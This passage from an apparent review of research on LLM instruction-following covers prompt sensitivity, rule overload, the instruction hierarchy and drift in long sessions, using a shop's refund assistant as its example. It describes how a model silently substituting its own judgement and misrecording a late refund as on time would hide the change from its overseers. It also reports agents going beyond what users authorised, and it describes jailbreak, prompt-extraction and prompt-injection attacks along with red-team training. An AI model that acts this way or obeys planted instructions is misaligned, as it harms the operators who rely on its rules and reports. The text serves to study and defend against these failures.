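The 35% is 0.9¹⁰. Model B is better if somebody checks the answers and can try again, and Model A is better if mistakes go unnoticed. Real models show milder versions of this contrast. Faghih and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had average MMLU scores within 0.1 points of each other. Llama-3 scored 10 points higher when a model had to answer correctly under all five wordings of a question, but 9 points lower when one correct answer was enough.

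### What IFEval++ changes

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, applied reliable@k to 46 models. They built IFEval++ by generating nine "cousin prompts" for each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, whose requirements a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. The paper's abstract gives this drop of about 36 points as "61.8%", which is relative to the model's original score.

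These drops are not falls in average accuracy. Even if no version were harder than the original, a model that had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and whose failures were independent, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten more often than that because its failures clustered.

Only three of the nine cousins keep the meaning the same. Three others add a further requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, though the program still checks only the original one. The last three change the requirement itself or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to meet. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the added requirements and 88.7% for the changed ones. Prompt sensitivity in the strict sense therefore lowered its score by about 5 points, and the rest of the drop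 came from changes to what the prompt asked for.

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions and answer format | Questions | Average accuracy and rankings |
| Su and colleagues | One character between examples | Questions and examples | Average accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues | Wording, extra requirements or the requirement itself | Type of requirement | Share of tasks passed in all ten versions |

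Hua and colleagues can be right that ordinary rewording barely changes a model's average score, and Dong and colleagues can also be right that few models handle every version of a request. The first two studies in the table do conflict, which scoring and the unusualness of some separators may explain. Calling sensitivity an "artifact" is an overstatement, because many individual answers remain unstable even with careful scoring. But the 76-point swings are a poor guide to what a shop should expect when it rephrases its refund rule.

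### Tests of alignment and a medical example

Wording matters more when a test is meant to show whether a model is honest or safe. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small group on a training course tested 14 models on 26 rewritten versions of a few prompts. The prompts tested honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's opinion without good reason. In the sycophancy test, rewriting changed nearly every model's score more than rerunning the original did, but the direction varied. Only presenting the request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy, mainly in weaker models. That change arguably makes it a different request, and seven original prompts are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect.

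Two larger checks suggest that wording adds noise but doesn't usually overturn a result. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models put living beings first in cases such as rain falling on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, none of the four models made significantly different choices on average. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which measures sycophancy in models that read images, tests several conditions, each with different wordings. The spread between conditions was 2.1 times the spread between wordings. The standard deviation between wordings was 0.45 in log-odds, enough to raise a sycophancy rate from 50% to 61%. A tester who used one wording per condition could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the condition.

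Rewording a medical prompt can change the model's diagnosis. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes the case of a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original prompt, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model kept the diagnosis but ignored the required output format. When the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs and needs different treatment.

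One case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often it does. Alkaeed tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, along with small medical ones, and its rewording didn't always preserve the prompts' meaning. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope". The method relies on similarity between word vectors, which shows that two terms occur in similar contexts, but not that one can replace the other. A hospital would need clinicians to approve each rewording before it could count a changed diagnosis as prompt sensitivity.

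### Adding rules

System prompts tend to grow, since each complaint to the shop may lead to another rule. Adherence to each rule can fall as more are added, as Anand and Chattaraj found with sets of five. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested much larger sets, from 10 rules to 160. Models had to write a short essay that satisfied every rule at once. Every set included five rules that fixed the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. A program checked 160 essays for each combination of model and number of rules.

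| Share of essays that satisfied every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

No essay satisfied all of 120 or 160 rules. Adding rules gives a model more chances to fail, but that alone would not cause so large a decline. Sonnet 5's 94% with ten rules means it followed each rule 99.4% of the time, if failures are independent. At that rate it would have satisfied all of 40 rules in 77% of essays and all of 80 in 60%. According to Eliav, the added rules were also individually easier than the five fixed ones. The model must therefore have become worse at following each rule, or the rules must have made each other harder to follow, as it is hard for anyone to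 fit dozens of required words into an essay of fixed length.

These figures may not apply to the shop's own prompt. All of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, whereas a help desk with 80 rules may need only six for a given reply. The measure is also strict, since one missing word out of 80 counts as failure. The decline itself is well established, though. Eliav cites earlier work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models up to 500 keyword rules and found that the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then fell sharply. They also found that overloaded models were more likely to follow earlier instructions, which is a reason to put the most important rules first.

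Format made little difference to most models. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, a markdown bulleted list, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. With 80 rules, its adherence per rule was 11 points lower for prose and 15 lower for a table than for plain text, often because it returned a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 7 points and lowered Gemini's by 9, so a layout that works for one model may be a poor choice for another.

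### Changing the order of steps

The order in which a model must follow instructions can matter even more. In *RIFT*, Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) gave six open models numbered lists of 10 to 300 quiz questions. Each question ended with the number of the question to answer next. In "linear" prompts, this was the next question in the list. In "jumping" prompts, the model had to move ahead by a fixed number and wrap around at the end of the list. With ten questions and jumps of three, the order is 1, 4, 7, 10, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8. Both versions used the same questions, and the models also answered each one separately as a baseline.

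| Model | One question at a time | List in order | List with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline "72%" drop is in percentage points, from 75.3% to 2.4%. Accuracy falls by 35 points even when the questions are listed in the normal order, so that part of the drop reflects length and load. The jumps account for the other 38 points. In the jumping prompts, almost all correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions, after which the models usually lost their place in the sequence.

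The collapse in scores overstates how much knowledge the models lost. Models had to return a bare list of answers, so skipping one question put every later answer in the wrong position. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the errors came from answering the wrong question. The instructions also forbade commentary, so the models couldn't write the question number beside each answer, which would probably have helped them keep track. People would also struggle with 300 jumps under those conditions. A procedure with two or three jumps ("if the order came in two parcels, go to step 7") is much easier to follow, but the shop can avoid even this risk by listing the steps in the order the assistant should carry them out.

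### What reduces the problem

Extra reasoning before the answer makes models more reliable in some cases but not others. In tests by Dong and colleagues, more reasoning usually raised reliable@10, especially for GPT-5-mini, but lowered it for Qwen3-32B. Faghih and colleagues found that the effect also varied by task. When they switched on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, the share of school mathematics problems solved in every wording rose for all six. On MMLU, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points on average, although accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3 points. A developer can't assume that a reasoning mode makes a prompt more reliable without testing it on the intended task.

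Resampling works better where a program can recognise a good reply. Dong and colleagues drew several replies to each IFEval++ prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any reply met the requirements. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model on a single try, and the gains levelled off at around 12 replies. The result depends on having a perfect checker, because the program that picked the replies also graded them. The shop could write such a checker for its 120-word limit and its case numbers, but it is harder to check whether a reply discloses too much. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because when Dong and colleagues had two models rate their confidence that they would follow a prompt, the ratings predicted success hardly better than chance.

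Retries are more useful when the wording changes between attempts. In the controlled test by Faghih and colleagues, five attempts with five wordings were up to 10 points more likely to include a success than five attempts with one wording. They were also up to 11 points less likely to all succeed, so a developer who tests a prompt only by rerunning it will overestimate its reliability. Varied wording also makes judge models more stable. Subasic and colleagues combined verdicts from several wordings and got 86% of the full gain in stability at about twice the cost of a single prompt. Using all the wordings on every item cost five times as much as a single prompt.

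Some fixes take almost no effort. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the character that separated the examples, the smaller Llama's average on a test of common sense rose from 30% to 58%. Line breaks were a good separator for all the models. Fine-tuning on reworded prompts can also help, but it takes far more work.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best scores over checked rewordings alongside the usual score. Testing more than one wording needn't take more runs. Faghih and colleagues found that, on five of their six benchmarks, asking half of the questions in two wordings each estimated average success about as precisely as asking all of them once. With 200 test conversations, the shop could run 100 of them in two wordings and look first at the cases where the assistant grants the refund in one wording and declines it in the other.

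## Which instruction wins when two conflict

A customer's demand for a refund on day 45 conflicts with the refund rule the shop gave its assistant. The assistant should follow the shop's rule under the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that models are trained to give different sources of text.

### The order of authority

Wallace and colleagues proposed the hierarchy in 2024. Their original order put the provider's system message first, the user's messages second and the output of tools last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* that the hierarchy can protect against three kinds of misuse. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to break its safety rules. In prompt extraction, a user gets it to reveal confidential instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In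 all three, text from a less trusted source overrides text from a more trusted one.

OpenAI has since added more levels. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, had six.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself, which nobody can override | No help with building biological weapons |
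| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages | Different behaviour for younger users |
| Developer | The company that builds on the model | The shop's 30-day refund rule |
| User | The person in the conversation | "Please refund my boots" |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, the model's earlier replies | A product review that tells the assistant to issue refunds |

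OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so it puts the shop's system prompt at the developer level. Most researchers use "system" for whatever the developer writes.

The model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully behave this way.

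Guo and colleagues write the core of the procedure as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that the i-th source would accept, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the shop wants replies under 120 words and a customer asks for an answer in Spanish. The assistant can satisfy both, so it should write a short reply in Spanish. If another customer asks for 500 words, no reply can satisfy both, so the assistant should ignore the customer's request. If a customer asks for 500 words in Spanish, the formula, taken literally, would discard the request for Spanish as well as the length, because it treats all instructions from one source as a single set. Guo and colleagues' description in words is more sensible, since it drops only the instructions that conflict. Neither version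 helps when it's unclear which replies a rule allows, as with an order that arrives in two parcels.

### Training a model to keep the order

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built a training set to make models follow the hierarchy more firmly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each prompt several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each task contains a high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a gap for a lower-priority message. A second model, with no safety guardrails, fills the gap. It tries a message, checks whether the rule held, and revises the message, so the attacks become harder as the trained model improves. The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so that a failure reflects the wrong priority rather than a lack of ability.

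A model could do well in such training just by refusing everything that mentions a password. Some tasks therefore penalise refusal, for instance by stating that a password isn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but a helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Someone who compared only how well the two versions resist customers could therefore choose the less helpful one.

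With all the tasks included, training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly less appealing in ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

A harder test used 127 people, who could keep revising their attacks and earned bonuses for successful ones. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, averaging 52 attempts per task against the retrained model. Adding a second copy of the model to check each reply reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%. The shop most needs to stop the few customers who would try 52 times to get a refund.

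Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After this training, similar reminders improved robustness little and sometimes lowered it, and they reduced ability more. Old reminders are therefore worth retesting after a move to a better-trained model.

### Adherence by kind of requirement

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. All three work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some conflicts, the user contradicts the system prompt; in others, a tool's output contains an instruction that would interfere with the user's request. The table shows average adherence to the higher-priority instruction.

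| Requirement | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Limits on disclosure | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Details of permitted actions, such as their target | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
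| Keeping to the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On similar tasks without a conflict, models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so most of these failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4.

Models had some odd weaknesses that the averages don't show. They obeyed a ban on one specific tool in 89.5% of cases but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Instructions planted in tool outputs changed the language of the reply more than half the time, whereas attempts to extract another customer's support ticket failed in 86.8% of cases. A model could also do well against users but much worse against planted instructions. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2% respectively.

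McCauley and colleagues also found that indirect requests can be harder for models to handle than open challenges. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a user might openly challenge the ban by telling the model to say the word anyway, or might innocently ask for "a couple of examples". Adherence averaged 85.8% for open challenges and 83.1% for indirect requests. In the shop, a customer would be making an indirect request if she asked the assistant to put the price of the boots towards her next order and never mentioned the refund policy.

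The gap of 2.7 points is small, and its direction varied between models. Grok 4.20 did 10 points worse on the indirect requests, while Qwen 3 235B did about 6 points better. The wording of the rules may also explain part of the gap. The figure for open challenges combines about 78% under plainly stated rules with about 93% under rules that also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. That extra instruction seems likely to help most against open challenges, so the gap might shrink or reverse for a shop whose prompt only states its rules plainly. The finding is still a good reason to test both kinds of request.

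A short warning against overrides raised the score from 78% to 93%, so it seems well worth adding. When the rules also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score fell to 85%, partly because a reply had to meet two requirements. Warnings about tool outputs helped much less predictably. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite each followed the user over planted text about 31% of the time. A detailed warning raised Grok's rate to 88.9% but Nova's only to 35.2%.

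### Models that side with the user

A high or low score doesn't show whether a model responds to the source of an instruction at all. It might just prefer plain prose to JSON (a data format), whoever asks for it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these possibilities with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in the past or the present tense. They ran each pair both ways round, with each instruction taking a turn in the system prompt. They also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first. Subtracting this from the share of cases in which the model followed the system prompt gives the effect of placing an instruction there:

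system authority delta = (system instruction followed) − (same instruction followed when it comes first in the user's message)

| Pattern | Model and change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Gemma-4-31B +45, gpt-oss-20b +20, Gemma-4-E4B +19 |
| No effect | Gemma-3-27B +2, Gemma-4-E2B −3 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Qwen2.5-7B −15, two Llama models −26 and −29 |

All eight models followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When instructions conflicted, the rate of following the system prompt ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. Gemma-3-27B's result is probably due to its input format, which has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software pastes the system prompt into the user's message.

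The name "anti-hierarchy" is slightly misleading, because a model that gave extra weight to the latest message could produce the same numbers as one that treated the system prompt as less authoritative. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that position does matter for some models. When the conflicting instructions were surrounded by realistic text, Qwen3.5-122B followed the operator (the company deploying the model) in 15% of cases, down from 47%. In conflicts that didn't involve the operator, the same model became about 25 percentage points more likely to follow the later instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator in 76–85% of bare conflicts and 46–70% of those in realistic text. The added text also made the prompts longer, so realism alone may not explain the drop. But the drop is large enough that operators should test conflicts inside their full system prompts rather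 than as isolated pairs of sentences.

### Internal signs of which side will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B's internal states to find out whether a model that sides with the user has simply failed to detect the conflict. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, on the state at the last token before the reply. The best probe predicted which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

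A classifier can reach much of that accuracy without access to the model's internals. One given only the type of conflict, the phrasing of each instruction and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%, because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore count only the remaining 17 points as evidence of information beyond those three inputs. They found similar margins of 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for gpt-oss-20b.

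Even the 17-point gap may be an overestimate, because the comparison classifier only adds a score for the conflict to a score for which instruction is in the system prompt. If a model always prefers prose to JSON and bullets to numbered lists, whether it follows the system prompt depends on the particular combination of conflict and arrangement, which a sum of separate scores can't capture. A classifier that treated each combination as a separate case would be a fairer comparison and would probably narrow the gap.

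A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test for use, Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied activation steering to Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They trained one probe per conflict, averaged the four directions and added the result to the model's internal state. The share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%, although two of the eight combinations of conflict and arrangement stayed near zero. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes on these conflicts yielded only 16%, so an accurate probe doesn't necessarily locate something that controls behaviour.

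The evidence supports the claim that a model's state before its first word contains information about which instruction will win, and that changing the state can change the winner. It doesn't establish that the model represents the shop as having authority over the customer, because the state of a model about to write JSON must contain some sign of that format, whatever the reason for choosing it. The steering experiments cover one model and four conflicts over format and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether steering would work on conflicts over safety or meaning. The result may not extend to a refund rule, which is quite different from a choice between bullets and numbers.

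### Wrong party, open refusal or silent override

Suppose a customer was in hospital on day 30 and asks on day 31 to return unworn boots. A supervisor tells the assistant to apply the 30-day rule. The instruction can fail to take effect in three different ways.

| Outcome | What the assistant does | What the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Following the wrong party | Refunds her because she insists | The log shows her demand and the refund |
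| Declining openly | Tells the supervisor that it won't turn her down, and hands over the case | The disagreement, before any money moves |
| Substituting its own judgement silently | Refunds her and records the request as on time | Nothing, unless somebody checks the dates |

A test that only checks whether the assistant issued a refund would count the first and last outcomes as the same failure. A tester can tell them apart by removing the customer's demand for a refund. If she mentions the hospital but asks only for the returns address, and the assistant still refunds her, it isn't giving in to a demand.

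A model can ignore a planted instruction and still do what the user asked. McCauley and colleagues sampled 10,000 cases in which a model had ignored planted text and found that it had fully or substantially completed the user's task in about 96% of them.

An operator's order can lead a model to act against its own judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what the open model OLMo-3 judged right on reflection with what it then did in 126 scenarios. The model took the action it had judged wrong 10% of the time without an incentive, 19% with one, and 58% when the operator explicitly ordered it to. The scenarios were selected partly by how the model acted, so these percentages don't carry over to everyday use. A model would probably resist less if an instruction were merely unwise rather than wrong.

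Agents can also overstep when nobody opposes them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scored three models from 1 to 10 on how far they went beyond what the user had authorised. The averages were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about seven in ten samples got the lowest score. The situation mattered more than the model. A narrow check for one behaviour involving a colleague's credentials flagged 1–6% of samples, while a check for another involving a locked source flagged 87–94%. The low averages are reassuring about agents in general, but developers need the figures for the situations their agents will meet.

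When a judge model is used to look for silent overrides, its verdict on one rule can also depend on whether it is given other rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models a simplified version of the Model Spec's 57 rules. The judges were usually more lenient about a rule when given all the rules than when given that rule alone. All six were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than those given. In one case, a reply told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation of the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given all of them.

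The lenient verdict may be right, since one rule can properly limit another. But asking about the whole list of rules at once may hide the violations a shop most wants to find. The shop could separately ask a judge whether the assistant did anything nobody had authorised, and have a person read the flagged cases.

### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that it wants models to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to interpret what people want.

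This gives models more to consider but no new authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to the passages he quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants undermines that person's control. OpenAI therefore allows the model to point out a likely regret, for instance before a user sends an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI.

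Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The late boots may be a more difficult case. OpenAI's 2025 procedure already let a model set aside an instruction that looked like a mistake. If the prompt said "3 days" and the shop's returns page said 30, the model would have good reason to suspect a typo. But the shop probably meant to set a 30-day limit with no exception for illness, even if that is bad for business.

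### A lawful instruction that looks unwise

Suppose no law entitles the customer to a refund, and the model estimates that turning her away will lose the shop more in goodwill than the boots are worth. Should the model follow the rule?

The case for strict obedience is that the model can't check the hospital stay, and the shop may have heard many similar stories from people returning worn boots. The shop also bears the consequences of a wrong decision. Poor judgement in a model can affect more customers than poor judgement in a human clerk, because one model may answer all of them and repeat the same error thousands of times.

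Obedience is risky, however, when the person giving the instruction shouldn't be trusted. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested twelve models on instructions that conflicted with payoffs. Seven followed instructions so consistently that the study classes them as exploitable, although they could also be stopped. Only two, both from Anthropic, accepted correction without being exploitable. The sample is small, but their results suggest that a developer can make a model correctable without making it obey everyone.

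An assistant that objects openly applies the rule, tells the customer that a person will look at her case, and sends the supervisor a short note explaining why a refund might be worthwhile. This works well for the late boots, because the shop can still pay tomorrow. It works less well when a customer wants to cancel an order that leaves the warehouse in ten minutes, or when nobody at the shop reads the notes. If the assistant objected to every refusal, its supervisors would soon start ignoring its objections.

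The argument for discretion is that no list of rules covers every case, and that a sensible clerk would simply take the boots back. This is a good reason for the shop to let the assistant make exceptions, but the assistant needs the shop's permission first. If it makes exceptions silently, the shop can't tell wise ones from costly ones or learn that the rule needs changing. For refunds, open objection is therefore the better default until the shop grants some discretion in writing. For example, the shop could allow the assistant to extend the limit by up to seven days for illness if it records each extension. A refund on day 31 would then follow the shop's instructions.

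## Whether instructions last through long sessions

A refund rule that allows seven extra days helps only if the assistant still applies it in the 60th message. Drift is the fall in adherence over a long session. To measure it, a tester has to compare early and late replies under the same rule, because a late failure alone could come from an assistant that ignored the rule from the start.

### Three causes of drift

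| Cause | Example | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction has left the context | The software replaces old messages with a summary that omits a customer's request to wait | Search the text that the model now receives |
| The instruction is still there but gets little attention | Sixty long messages follow a short system prompt | Increase the model's attention to the instruction and see whether adherence recovers |
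| The model can state the instruction but breaks it | The assistant quotes the 120-word limit and then writes 200 words | Ask for the rules in a copy of the conversation |

A model that pays little attention to an instruction can look just like one that knows the instruction and breaks it. Asking the model about its rules makes it attend to them, so a correct answer doesn't show how much the rules affected what it wrote to a customer.

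Early research focused on attention. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues studied how well chatbots keep to a system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues proposed that drift occurs because the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

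Kenneth Li and colleagues tried three remedies on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the next token, worked very well in the first round but poorly in long conversations. Repeating the system prompt worked better but used up much of the context window. Split-softmax, which reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt, worked about as well as repetition without taking up any context. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure of eight rounds is mainly of historical interest.

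### How a prompt's influence fades

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) analyses mathematically how fast a prompt's influence fades. The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it. The analysis follows two different prompts with the same text and compares the model's internal states at each later token. Any difference between the states must come from the prompts.

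The proof starts from a simple count. If a model attended equally to every token, a 500-token system prompt would get half of the attention after another 500 tokens and 5% after another 9,500. Real models attend unevenly, but in this type of network an attention score can't exceed some fixed size B, so one token can outweigh another by a factor of at most e^(2B). After t further tokens, a prompt of P tokens therefore gets at most this share of the attention:

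Pe^(2B) / (P + t)

The share shrinks towards zero as t grows. Later tokens also absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. This slows the decline, but each extra layer adds only a logarithmic factor. In a model with L layers, the difference between the internal states is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on P or t.

The theorem assumes that every layer normalises its input before processing it, as most current models do, and that attention covers the whole text rather than just a sliding window. It also assumes that internal states never get too close to zero before normalisation. Xiang checked this on sample texts but didn't prove it for all texts.

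The constant C is very large. In the early layers of a small trained model, the token with the most attention typically outweighed the one with the least by more than ten million to one. The bound therefore permits almost any amount of influence until the text is many millions of tokens long, so it doesn't imply that the shop's assistant must lose its refund rule by the 60th message.

Xiang also measured the decline in models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, making the text 64 times longer cuts the difference to about 8% of its earlier size. But the later text was encyclopedia passages unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use for predicting it. A refund rule becomes relevant again when a customer asks for a refund, and its influence may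 well recover then.

In a real conversation, the prompt also shapes the text that follows it. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from the text around the 512th token with over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier could no longer detect the prompt's details, phrasing or genre. A rule that affects every reply, such as ending with the case number, may last in the same way, because each earlier reply is another example of it. The refund rule has no earlier examples to reinforce it if nobody mentions refunds until the 60th message.

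To test whether more attention helps, Xiang raised the attention scores of an instruction to answer only in French. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, this increased the share of 2,048-token samples that stayed in French throughout from 31% to 94%. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text.

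The gains were smaller in conversations of eight turns. Of 32 conversations, 25 stayed entirely in French without a boost and 27 to 29 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. As a side effect, the boost raised the share of long single replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to 56–69%. Low attention seems to cause drift in small models, but a shop that rents a model can't use the boost because, like activation steering, it requires access to the model's internals.

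### Restating a rule and still breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured the gap between recalling a constraint and obeying it. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. Seven models each wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns, while the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation, so its answer couldn't act as a reminder in the original.

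The models restated the briefs almost perfectly, but many of their final proposals did not satisfy the briefs. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of runs in which the model restated the brief correctly but a judge model found a constraint stretched or broken. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate.

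These rates are a poor measure of drift. About 91% of the failures Opus found were stretches, not clear violations. The rates also include proposals that would have failed at the first attempt. Judging by the average scores, Opus faulted roughly 22% of single-turn proposals, and GPT-5.4 faulted about two-thirds of them. The human raters' comparison is more informative. They found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

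The pressure mattered more than the number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about 0.3 points lower under pressure than when the user only wrote "Continue" for the same number of turns. This partly resembles the instruction conflicts described earlier, since a request for another component is hard to reconcile with a tight budget. The shop will probably have more trouble with a customer who keeps asking for a little flexibility than with one who only talks for a long time.

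*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) reports a steeper decline on DRIFT-BENCH, a different benchmark with nearly the same name. Its tasks are logic, scheduling and seating puzzles in which the user adds one to three constraints per turn. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. Software kept a running list of the constraints, and after models received feedback on their errors, this list was free of contradictions in at least 98% of the remaining failures. For example, the models had accepted that Bob was unavailable on Tuesday and then scheduled him for that day. But a typical puzzle ended with about twelve constraints, so the fall to 40% reflects both drift and the puzzles becoming much harder as constraints were added.

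### Drift varies by model

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests drift more fairly by keeping a single rule throughout. A user stated one lasting rule, such as always answering in three bullet points, then made related requests without repeating it. A reply counted as a success only if it both answered the request and followed the rule.

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
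| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% |

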